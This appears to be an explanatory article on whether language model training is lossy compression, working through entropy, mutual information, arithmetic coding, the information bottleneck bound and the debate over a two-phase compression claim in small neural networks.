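# Language model training as lossy compression: what models keep and what they forget

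## What it means to call training lossy compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train the model on trillions of these pieces, adjusting it to improve its predictions. The finished model is far smaller than its training text, and several writers have compared training to lossy compression, which shrinks a JPEG photograph by discarding detail. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a measurable claim in *Learning Is Forgetting*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue that a model learns by keeping the information that helps it predict text and discarding the rest.

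### Tokens, weights and representations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's tokenizer splits some languages into smaller pieces than others. In one example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens. The textbook also illustrates next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in that example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

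These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, sets them. Jurafsky and Martin liken it to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human subjects around 1950. The player guesses a hidden passage from left to right and learns the right answer after each mistake. In pretraining, the correction also changes the weights a little, making the right token more probable next time. Post-training then uses instructions with good responses, pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one, and problems whose answers a program can check.

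Most of the measurements by Conklin and colleagues concern OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive moments in training, so that outsiders can follow a model's development. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-weight model was pretrained on 3.90 trillion tokens of text, or 22.38 trillion bytes, nearly all of it from the web. Post-training uses much less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight model in the later Olmo 3 family was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion.

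The network is made of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Each layer computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token in the passage. This vector is the token's representation, written Z. It depends on the context as well as the token, so "bank" has one representation after "river" and another after "savings". The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new representations for each text, and they exist only while it processes that text.

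### Lossless and lossy codes

ZIP files and PNG images use lossless compression, which finds repetition in the data, stores it more briefly, and can restore the original bit for bit. This works because ordinary data contains repetition. Random data has no patterns to exploit, so lossless compression cannot shrink it.

JPEG and MP3 go further and permanently discard information. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin's essay accompanying the paper, gives the example of a phone photograph that takes about 25 megabytes as raw pixels and about 3 as a JPEG. JPEG drops slight variations of colour that the eye barely registers. MP3 drops frequencies outside human hearing, along with quiet sounds that louder ones mask.

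Which details a copy can lose without harm depends on what the copy is for. Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording, because engineers designed the format for human listeners. He takes a language model's purpose from its training objective. During pretraining, a detail is worth keeping if it helps to predict the next token. Post-training moves the target towards responses that people prefer, so on his account different details become worth keeping.

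The analogy has been around for some time. The science fiction author Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web in a *New Yorker* article that Willison (2023) recommended on his blog. Conklin grants that the idea is implicit in the word "model". The novelty he claims is quantitative evidence that pretraining is lossy compression.

### Entropy and mutual information

Evidence of that kind needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of a random quantity X is the average number of bits that it takes to specify its value:

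$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in specifying another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z.

Take a toy language in which every sentence has two words. The first word, X, is "red", "blue", "walk" or "run", each with probability 1/4. After "red" or "blue" the next word, Y, is always "car", and after "walk" or "run" it is always "home". Specifying X takes 2 bits and specifying Y takes 1. Now suppose that the representation Z records only whether the first word is a colour or a verb. Two candidates for X remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. No uncertainty about Y remains, so I(Y;Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Other representations of the same word do better or worse:

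| What Z records | I(X;Z), bits about the first word | I(Y;Z), bits about the next word |
|---|---|---|
| The whole word | 2 | 1 |
| Colour or verb | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the word begins with "r" | 1 | 0 |

Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. The colour-or-verb code discards half the information in the input but predicts as well as a full copy. The first-letter code is equally small but useless for prediction. Good compression in this sense means low complexity for the expressivity achieved. Information bottleneck theory defines this trade-off mathematically.

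### The older, lossless view

A long-established result also links language models to lossless compression. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested it on large models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) by combining each model with an arithmetic coder, a program that turns probabilities into a string of bits.

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually occurs, then divides that slice in the same way for the next symbol, and so on through the text. In the paper's worked example, the text is "AIXI". The letter A has probability 0.45 and takes the slice from 0 to 0.45. The next letter, I, narrows this to the slice from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the coder identifies the final slice by writing a binary number inside it, here the seven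 bits 0101010. A decoder with the same model makes the same divisions and uses the number to recover the text.

A probable symbol leaves a wide slice, and a wide slice takes few digits to identify. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so in the textbook's example "all" would cost about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. For a whole text, with tokens w₁ to wₙ, the costs add up, and the length of the code, apart from a small overhead, is

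$$-\log_2 p(w_1) - \log_2 p(w_2 \mid w_1) - \dots - \log_2 p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

This sum is also the loss that pretraining minimises. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore losslessly compress that text into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

The savings are large. On a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues got the file down to 8.3 percent of its size with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 70 billion weights, where the ordinary compression program gzip reached 32.3 percent. Chinchilla also beat PNG on patches of photographs and the audio format FLAC on recorded speech, although its developers had trained it mainly on text. (The abstract gives 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 for speech, the results table 48.0 and 21.0; the model wins on either set of figures.)

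All these rates leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Counting the model at two bytes per weight raises Chinchilla's rate on Wikipedia to 14,008.3 percent, since the model takes up 140 gigabytes and the text only one. The rate for a small network of 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text, rose only from 17.0 to 17.7 percent. Large models save space overall only on very large bodies of text. *Information Capacity* (2025) still uses the lossless view to rate models, measuring how well they compress text relative to the computation they need.

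All of this compression is lossless. A poor model makes the file longer, but the decoder still recovers every letter because the file contains whatever the model failed to predict. In Shannon's game, anyone who can reproduce the player's guesses needs only the list of corrections to rebuild the passage. The claim that training is lossy concerns what a model retains without such a list. The length of the code depends only on the model's output probabilities, so two models with the same loss on a text compress it equally well, whatever their internal representations keep or drop. Conklin and colleagues therefore treat the lossless results as separate from their own, and those results do not count for or against their thesis.

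### Two things that training might compress

"Compression" can mean encoding the training text in the weights during pretraining, or encoding the current input in the network's representations. The argument that information is lost is very different in the two cases.

Simple arithmetic is nearly enough to show that the weights are a lossy compression of the training text. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, about 1/1,600 the size of OLMo 2's pretraining text. Even if a lossless coder could compress all that text to 8.3 percent of its size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, the result would take up about 1,900 gigabytes, more than 130 times the size of the weights. The web is more repetitive than an encyclopedia in places, but hardly by enough to close that gap. "It has to forget", Conklin writes of the model. Example forgetting is the loss from the weights of a particular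 text seen earlier in training. The arithmetic shows that some of it is unavoidable, but not which texts are lost or how soon.

The representations have no such shortage of space. OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. A representation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each has 65,536 bits, and the network computes one at every layer. A single representation could hold the current token and a great many earlier ones in full. If representations do lose detail about the text the model is reading now, which is input forgetting, the cause is something other than lack of space. Measurements are needed to determine whether this loss occurs.

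Either kind of forgetting can occur without the other. Suppose a web page containing a street address appears once, early in pretraining. Developers often train on their data only once, so the page may never appear again, and by the end of training the model may be unable to complete the address, which is example forgetting. If a user pastes the page into the prompt, the same model can copy the address correctly because its representations now contain it. Conversely, a model can recite a famous poem from its weights while its later layers no longer encode whether the user typed one space or two after the title.

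Conklin's essay and paper concern different kinds of forgetting. The essay argues from trillions of tokens and billions of weights, so its argument is about example forgetting. The paper measures how much the representations reveal about the text passing through the model, which bears on input forgetting. The two kinds of forgetting are connected because training shapes both the weights and the representations they compute. But a fall in I(X;Z) between two checkpoints does not show that the weights have lost any particular web page, nor does the small size of the weights show that I(X;Z) has fallen.

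"Forgetting" also has a third use. When developers train a finished model on a new task, it can lose a skill it had before, which researchers usually call catastrophic forgetting. Princeton University gives an example from robotics, where a model that understands images and text often loses that understanding when it is trained to control a robot. Input forgetting and example forgetting, by contrast, can both happen during a single pretraining run, while the model's abilities improve.

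### The thesis and what would test it

Conklin and colleagues write that models learn by "retaining only information in their training data relevant to their objective(s)". They expect this to explain generalisation, the ability to do well on text that was not in the training data. Part of the reasoning is an old principle of statistics that the simplest model consistent with the data is preferable. A more complex model may fit its training data better but do worse on new cases, because it has fitted chance patterns as well as regularities.

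The essay also explains how discarding detail could help a model handle new inputs. In a lossless store, which behaves like a lookup table, two slightly different recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common, so what a system has learned about one doesn't help with the other. A code that discards the incidental differences puts the two recordings close together. Conklin draws on the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of treating two things as equivalent falls exponentially with the distance between their representations. On this account, a language model can handle a new prompt because the prompt lands near others for which the model already has sensible outputs.

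Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, reports a more everyday version that Conklin gave in a podcast interview. Someone learns to make an omelette by watching a cook who uses a red bowl and a fork. If they retain every detail, they will not recognise an omelette that began in a blue bowl, but if they retain only "eggs in a pan", they have lost too much to make an omelette themselves.

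The argument is plausible, but it conflates placing similar things close together with discarding information. Generalisation in Shepard's sense depends on the first, and a code can rearrange its inputs without discarding any of them. A library that shelves its books by subject puts similar books side by side and still has every book. A model might likewise place prompts with similar continuations near one another while small differences between their representations preserve the exact wording. It would then generalise for the reason Conklin gives, without having forgotten its input.

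Three findings would support the claim that training is lossy compression. First, complexity should fall during pretraining while expressivity holds up, as Conklin and colleagues report for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 but not for the 1-billion-weight version. Second, the fall should appear under more than one method of estimating information, since nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model. Third, models that carry less surplus information should do better on tests unrelated to the text used for the measurement, preferably in a way that size or training quality doesn't already explain.

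It would be evidence against the thesis if models kept improving with no fall in complexity, or if the fall disappeared under a different estimator. The most direct challenge would be to show that the exact input can still be recovered from a fully trained model's representations. The claim that models keep only the relevant information would then be false as stated, and its defenders would have to explain in what weaker sense the irrelevant detail is lost.

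## The information bottleneck and its bound

To judge whether a model keeps only the relevant information, we need to know how little a code could keep while predicting equally well. For any problem with known probabilities, information theory answers this with a curve called the information bottleneck bound, which gives the most expressivity any code can have at each level of complexity.

### Rate-distortion theory

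The bound grew out of rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of the limits of lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits per symbol that a compressed copy uses. The distortion is the copy's average error on some chosen scale, such as the fraction of wrong symbols or the squared difference in brightness between pixels. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

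$$R(D) = \min_{p(z\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,z)]\,\le\, D} I(X;Z)$$

Here d(x,z) is the error from representing x by z, and the encoder p(z|x) is the probability of assigning code z to input x. The encoder may be partly random. Mutual information serves as the rate because an encoder that encodes long blocks of symbols together can reduce the average number of bits per symbol to I(X;Z).

For a record of fair coin flips, if distortion is the fraction of wrong flips, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = 1 − h(D). Here h(D) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect record takes one bit per flip. With half a bit per flip, storing every second flip and guessing the rest would get about 25 percent of all flips wrong. The lowest possible error rate at that storage is about 11 percent, because h(0.11) is about 0.5, and good codes for long blocks come close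 to it.

All of this requires a distortion function, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that choosing one determines which features of the signal matter. In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and preserves every word, so it is an excellent code for a reader but a poor one for recognising the speaker. Nobody knows the correct distortion function for speech sounds. Tishby and colleagues therefore replaced it with a second variable, Y, that the code should help to predict. For a recording, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and for a language model it is the text that comes next.

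### The bottleneck objective

The method looks for the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

The objective penalizes complexity and rewards expressivity, and β sets the weight of expressivity relative to complexity. At β = 2, an extra bit about the input is worth keeping if it brings more than half a bit about the output. The method is called the information bottleneck because information about Y has to pass through the narrow code Z.

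When β is 0, only complexity counts, so the best code assigns every input the same symbol. When β is very large, the best code keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y. It still does not distinguish two inputs that predict exactly the same thing, since doing so would add complexity without adding expressivity.

The information plane plots every possible code as a point, with complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, define the bound directly as the best expressivity available at a complexity of at most r:

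$$F(r) = \max_{p(z\mid x)} I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Z) \le r$$

The curve never falls as r grows, and it is concave, so each further bit of complexity adds at most as much expressivity as the one before. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the curve separates the feasible and infeasible parts of the plane.

Changing β traces the curve. Codes with the same value of the objective lie on a straight line of slope 1/β, and the best code lies where the highest such line touches the curve. As β increases, the lines become flatter and the point of contact moves away from the origin. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes the same construction in rate-distortion theory, where each β corresponds to the point at which the curve R(D) has slope −β.

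### Two ceilings on expressivity

The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Applied to a code, it sets two ceilings:

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(X;Z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

A code Z cannot hold more information about the output Y than it holds about the input X, or more than X holds about Y. Both bounds require that Z depend on Y only through X. This condition is met if the encoder computes Z from X, with or without added randomness, and has no other access to Y.

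The condition fails if the encoder receives the answer. It can also fail if X covers only part of the encoder's input. Suppose that X is the current word, but the encoder also receives the previous word, which alone determines Y. Z can then record the previous word and predict Y perfectly while containing no information about X, which violates both upper bounds.

Where the condition holds, the distance to each ceiling has a meaning of its own:

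$$I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

$$I(X;Y) - I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) write in *What do your logits know?* that a representation can depart from the optimum by discarding relevant information or by retaining irrelevant information. I(X;Y|Z) measures the relevant information discarded, which is the predictive information in the input that the code has lost. I(X;Z|Y) is what the code reveals about the input to someone who already knows the output. When the output is uncertain, this is not all irrelevant information, because a code may need some of it to predict well.

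The ceilings also limit the useful values of β. Since expressivity never exceeds complexity, the objective cannot fall below zero when β is 1 or less, and a code that records nothing already achieves zero. The curve also cannot rise by more than one bit of expressivity per bit of complexity, which rules out the infinite slope at the origin that Tishby and colleagues describe.

### A four-word example

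A variant of the earlier toy language has the nouns "dog" and "river" and the verbs "sing" and "eat", all equally likely. Nouns and verbs alternate. Let X be the current word and Y the next word's part of speech. In the information plane, a code that keeps the whole word scores (2, 1), one that keeps only the part of speech scores (1, 1), and one that groups "dog" with "sing" and "river" with "eat" scores (1, 0). These scores match those of the earlier codes.

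The ceilings on I(Y;Z) here are the diagonal line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) and a horizontal line at 1 bit, the value of I(X;Y). The bound follows the diagonal from the origin to the corner where the two lines meet, then runs flat. The part-of-speech code is at the corner. The whole-word code is on the flat part, since it keeps one more bit about X than it needs to reach the same I(Y;Z).

Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the bound has this shape whenever the input fully determines the output. They point out two awkward consequences. First, changing β no longer traces the curve, because the optimum is at the corner for every β above 1 and at the origin for every β below 1, while at exactly 1 all the codes on the diagonal tie. Second, some codes on the bound are of little interest. For example, an encoder that records the part of speech half the time and a blank otherwise lies on the bound at (0.5,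 0.5), but it only deletes the answer at random.

Now suppose the class of the next word flips 10 percent of the time, so that a noun sometimes follows a noun. Someone who knows the current word's part of speech still has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next class. The part-of-speech code therefore moves to (1, 0.531), and knowing the exact word doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further.

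To find the rest of the bound, suppose that the code records the part of speech but gets it wrong with probability α. A prediction based on the code then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8α, which gives

$$I(X;Z) = 1 - h(\alpha), \qquad I(Y;Z) = 1 - h(0.1 + 0.8\alpha)$$

No other code does better at the same complexity. The proof uses a result called Mrs. Gerber's lemma, from which *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) derives the bottleneck solutions for two-valued variables of this kind. *Privacy-Constrained Remote Source Coding* (2016) uses the lemma to obtain a formula of the same form. In numbers:

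| What Z records | Complexity, bits | Expressivity, bits | Expressivity / complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole word | 2 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Part of speech | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Part of speech, wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.602 |
| Part of speech, wrong 25% of the time | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.629 |
| Part of speech, wrong 40% of the time | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.638 |
| "dog" or "sing" against "river" or "eat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

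The ratio in the last column rises towards 0.64 as complexity approaches zero, and no code can exceed 0.64. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) give the general rule in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. If a two-valued signal flips with probability δ, the largest possible ratio is (1 − 2δ)². When δ is 10 percent, this is 0.8² = 0.64. They call such results strong data-processing inequalities because they tighten the ordinary data-processing inequality, which only guarantees a ratio of at most 1.

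The diagonal is therefore looser than the true bound. At a complexity of 1 bit, it allows an expressivity of 1 bit, but the best possible code reaches only 0.531. The difference of 0.469 bits is I(X;Z|Y), the information the code provides about the current word when the next word's class is already known. It is above zero because the next word's class doesn't fully determine whether the current word was a noun or a verb. A code without those bits would predict the next class less well.

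Conklin and colleagues use the diagonal as their bound for language models, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the true frontier is generally lower. They measure closeness to the bound by the optimality ratio, which is expressivity divided by complexity. In the example, a perfect compressor that keeps all the predictive information scores 0.531. The code that gets the part of speech wrong 40 percent of the time scores higher, at 0.638, but holds almost no information about the next word. Both lie on the true bound, so a rising ratio can mean either that a code has moved closer to the bound or that it has moved along the bound towards recording less.

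How loose the diagonal is depends on the data. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a condition for a maximum ratio below 1: if each input is linked to every output that can follow it, the inputs and outputs must form a single connected network. If some words had continuations that never followed any other word, the network would split, and the true bound would match the diagonal near the origin. Text has many cases that come close to this, such as a rare first name that almost always precedes the same surname. The diagonal may therefore be a fair approximation for language at low complexity and a poor one at higher complexity, but this example isn't enough to tell how fair.

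### Solving for the best code

Most problems have no neat formula for the bound. Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal encoder must satisfy three equations at once:

$$p(z\mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)} \exp\Big(-\beta\, D\big[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\,\big]\Big)$$

$$p(z) = \sum_x p(x)\, p(z\mid x)$$

$$p(y\mid z) = \sum_x p(y\mid x)\, p(x\mid z)$$

The second equation adds up how often the encoder uses each code symbol, and the third averages the predictions of the inputs that share a symbol. In the encoder equation, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities serves as a substitute for another:

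$$D[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

An input is likely to receive a symbol that is already common and whose average prediction resembles the input's own. The factor N(x,β) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. Rate-distortion theory has an encoder equation of the same form, with a chosen distortion d(x,z) in place of D. In the bottleneck, the measure of error follows from the statistics of X and Y rather than being chosen. The input enters the formula only through its prediction p(y|x), so inputs with the same prediction, such as "dog" and "river", must have the same probabilities of receiving each symbol.

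Each equation depends on the others. The method for solving them adapts the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard procedure for computing rate-distortion curves. It starts with a guessed encoder, computes the resulting symbol frequencies and predictions, uses them to compute a new encoder, and repeats until the values converge.

In the noisy four-word language, suppose β = 2 and the code has two symbols, A and B. The initial encoder assigns nouns to A 60 percent of the time and verbs to B 60 percent of the time, so each symbol accounts for half of all words. The probability that a verb comes next is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 after A, and 0.42 after B. After a noun, the true probability is 0.9, which diverges from A's prediction by 0.252 and from B's by 0.510. Multiplying these divergences by −2 and taking exponentials gives weights of 0.604 and 0.360, so the new encoder assigns nouns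 to A 62.6 percent of the time. Repeating the update raises this percentage until it settles at 94.6, where the code has a complexity of about 0.70 bits and an expressivity of about 0.41 bits.

With β = 1.5 and the same start, the first round instead lowers 60 percent to 59.6, and the figure keeps falling towards 50, where the symbol no longer depends on the word. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, prove that there is a sharp threshold for β below which the best code records nothing. The threshold is 1 divided by the largest possible ratio of expressivity to complexity. That ratio is 0.64 here, so the threshold is 1.5625.

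Wu and colleagues also relate the threshold to groups of inputs. For a group Ω, they compute

$$\beta_0(\Omega) = \frac{1/p(\Omega) - 1}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid\Omega)}\left[\,p(y\mid\Omega)/p(y)\,\right] - 1}$$

and show that a useful code exists for every β above the lowest value that any group gives. A group gives a low value if it is large and confidently predicts an output that is uncommon elsewhere. The nouns give (2 − 1)/(1.64 − 1) = 1.5625, exactly the threshold, while "dog" alone gives 4.69. As β rises, the distinction between nouns and verbs is therefore the first to be worth recording. In larger problems, Tishby and colleagues found further transitions at higher values of β, at which the code splits into finer categories.

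A trained network can show the same threshold. Wu and colleagues trained networks on the bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20 percent of the labels. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than chance, and above it their accuracy rose sharply. The formula gives a threshold of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, for a perfect encoder and symmetric flips, so these networks needed a somewhat higher β. With very noisy labels the threshold rose to around 500.

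Tishby and colleagues prove that the iteration converges, because no step can increase the quantity it minimises, but different starting points can lead to different codes. In the example, an encoder that starts at exactly 50 percent never changes, because a code that records nothing always satisfies the equations. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) reports that the standard method also slows down or stalls near the transitions, and proposes smoother alternatives. A more fundamental problem is that the equations require the true probabilities p(x) and p(y|x), which are unknown for natural language.

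### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining does not solve these equations, but its loss is closely related to one half of the objective. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes a connection with compression under logarithmic loss, which is the same cost of −log₂ p that pretraining minimises. The lowest average cost that anyone can achieve from the code Z is

$$H(Y\mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z)$$

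More expressivity therefore permits a lower loss, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that minimising the loss amounts to maximising a lower bound on I(Y;Z).

The loss contains no term for complexity. In the four-word language, a model that represents the whole word can achieve the same loss as one that represents only the part of speech. If complexity still falls during pretraining, something other than the loss must be causing it, such as the limited size of the network or the way training adjusts its weights.

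Which distinctions are relevant also depends on the choice of Y. The difference between "dog" and "river" is irrelevant to the class of the next word, but it may determine which verb comes next or which pronoun appears a sentence later. Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has to support question answering, follow-up questions and other uses that nobody specifies in advance, and they consider its bottleneck target an open question. A code that is optimal for predicting the next token could be far too coarse for the rest of the conversation, so a code that looks wasteful by that standard may hold information the model will need later.

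## The two-phase claim in small networks and the dispute over it

The training loss doesn't reward compression, but Naftali Tishby, one of the inventors of the information bottleneck, and his colleagues proposed that the randomness of training produces it. They reported that small networks first learn to predict the labels and then spend most of training discarding information about the input. Critics disputed whether the networks discarded information, whether randomness was the cause, and whether compression helped them generalise. Conklin and colleagues now report the same two phases in a language model, so the same objections apply to their work.

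### Layers on the information plane

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated a layered network as a chain of codes. They had classifiers in mind, where X might be the pixels of an image and Y its category. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. By the data-processing inequality, information about Y that one layer loses cannot return in a later one:

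$$I(X;Y) \ge I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(Y;Z_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;\hat Y)$$

Here Z₁ is the first layer's representation, Z₂ the second's, and Ŷ the network's prediction. Information about X can also only fall from one layer to the next. Each layer is a point on the information plane, and the path from input to output therefore runs down and to the left. Comparing each point with the bottleneck bound measures how efficient that layer is.

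Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the layers have to compress because training data is limited. With n examples, the expressivity measured on the training data can exceed the true value by on the order of K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of distinct codes the layer uses and |Y| is the number of categories. A code with a complexity of I(X;Z) bits effectively has 2 to the power I(X;Z) values, so cutting complexity from 12 bits to 6 reduces K from 4,096 to 64. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". The argument doesn't establish that compression is necessary, because the formula describes the worst case and a network may do far better.

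This paper describes a path from layer to layer within a trained network. It contains no experiments and does not describe fitting followed by compression over the course of training, although Conklin and colleagues credit it with predicting those two phases. Its authors also saw no reason to believe that the training methods of the time would reach the optimal point.

### The 2017 experiment

The two-phase claim comes from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). The paper's information curves come from an artificial task much smaller than MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which Conklin and colleagues say the networks were trained.

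Each input was a string of 12 binary digits representing 12 points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible patterns. The label was 0 or 1, set by a rule that did not depend on how the sphere was rotated. This symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 groups, and a pattern's group is all that is needed to predict its label. An ideal code therefore needs at most 6 bits, compared with the input's 12. The rule was slightly random, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

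The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, here mostly tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. They then counted how often each combination of bins occurred across all 4,096 patterns. They repeated the procedure for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training samples.

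With 85 percent of the patterns as training data, expressivity rose during the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the data, and complexity then fell slowly over thousands more. By the end, the layers lay close to the bottleneck bound, each at a different value of β. With only 5 percent of the patterns, the first phase looked much the same, but in the second the layers also lost information about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting, the learning of chance features of the training sample, largely to the compression.

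Their explanation is based on stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. Each step uses a small random batch of examples to compute the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error fastest, and then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Early in training, different batches gave similar gradients, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient had become much smaller than the variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random, a process called diffusion. Compression began at the same time as the switch to diffusion.

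Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that diffusing weights settle into the most random distribution that still keeps the training error low. They claimed that this maximizes H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the input for someone who sees only the layer, and so reduces complexity. They also used diffusion to explain why depth helps. The time it takes, they argued, grows exponentially with the number of bits it removes, so several layers that each remove a few bits finish sooner than one that removes them all. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had still not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six had learned it within 400.

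They used MNIST only to examine the gradients, where they found the same switch from drift to diffusion. They took this as a sign that compression would follow, but did not measure compression itself.

### Saturation and the proposed cause

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. ReLU is a widely used activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Since it has no upper limit, they placed 100 bins between the lowest and highest activity seen during training. Complexity rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Tanh and ReLU differed in the same way in larger networks trained on MNIST, with an estimator that smooths the data instead of binning it.

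A single neuron can explain the difference between tanh and ReLU. Suppose a tanh neuron takes a random input from a standard normal distribution and multiplies it by a weight before applying tanh. With the 30 bins of the original study, a weight of 0.1 gives a complexity of about 2.6 bits, since most outputs fall into a few bins near zero. A weight of 1 spreads the outputs over all the bins and gives about 4.9 bits, nearly the maximum. At a weight of 100, the neuron is saturated, with almost every output close to −1 or 1, and complexity drops to about 1.2 bits. Weights generally grow during training, so complexity measured this way rises and then falls. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread out further as the weight grows, so complexity keeps rising.

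Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random batches cause compression. They computed each step from the whole training set, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. The switch from drift to diffusion also occurred in networks that never compressed. They also found a gap in the theory. Diffusion describes how the weights would vary across many training runs, whereas H(X|Z) describes uncertainty about the input to one trained network, and there is no general reason why maximising the variation in the weights should maximise uncertainty about the input.

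Tishby's side replied during the paper's public review, accusing Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presenting a ReLU network that showed both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Another group then developed an estimator called EDGE and found both phases in a ReLU network.

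*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used estimators that adapt to the range of a network's activity. It found compression without saturation, though the amount depended on the activation function and varied greatly between random starting weights. However, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. Following an earlier review, Lorenzen and colleagues count six published studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results.

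Saturation is therefore one route to compression, but probably not the only one. The replies give less support to the proposed cause, because finding compression in more networks doesn't explain why it also occurs without random batches.

### What a deterministic network can lose

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic problem that also applies to tanh networks. A trained network normally contains no randomness, so the same input always produces the same representation. If the activation function always increases, as tanh does, different inputs also produce different representations for almost all choices of weights, so the representation identifies the input exactly.

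For the 4,096 equally likely patterns of the 2017 task, the true I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. For inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite, so it cannot fall in either case. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the supposed compression disappeared and the curves flattened at the full entropy of the input. Even a layer of two neurons can preserve all the information in the input, because very small differences in its outputs can distinguish one input from another. Researchers have since proved a similar result for transformers, the type of network used for language models.

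The binned curves still changed in a consistent way, and Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the curves measured. They added a little random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, which makes I(X;Z) finite and able to change. Moderate noise barely affected performance. An MNIST classifier averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5.

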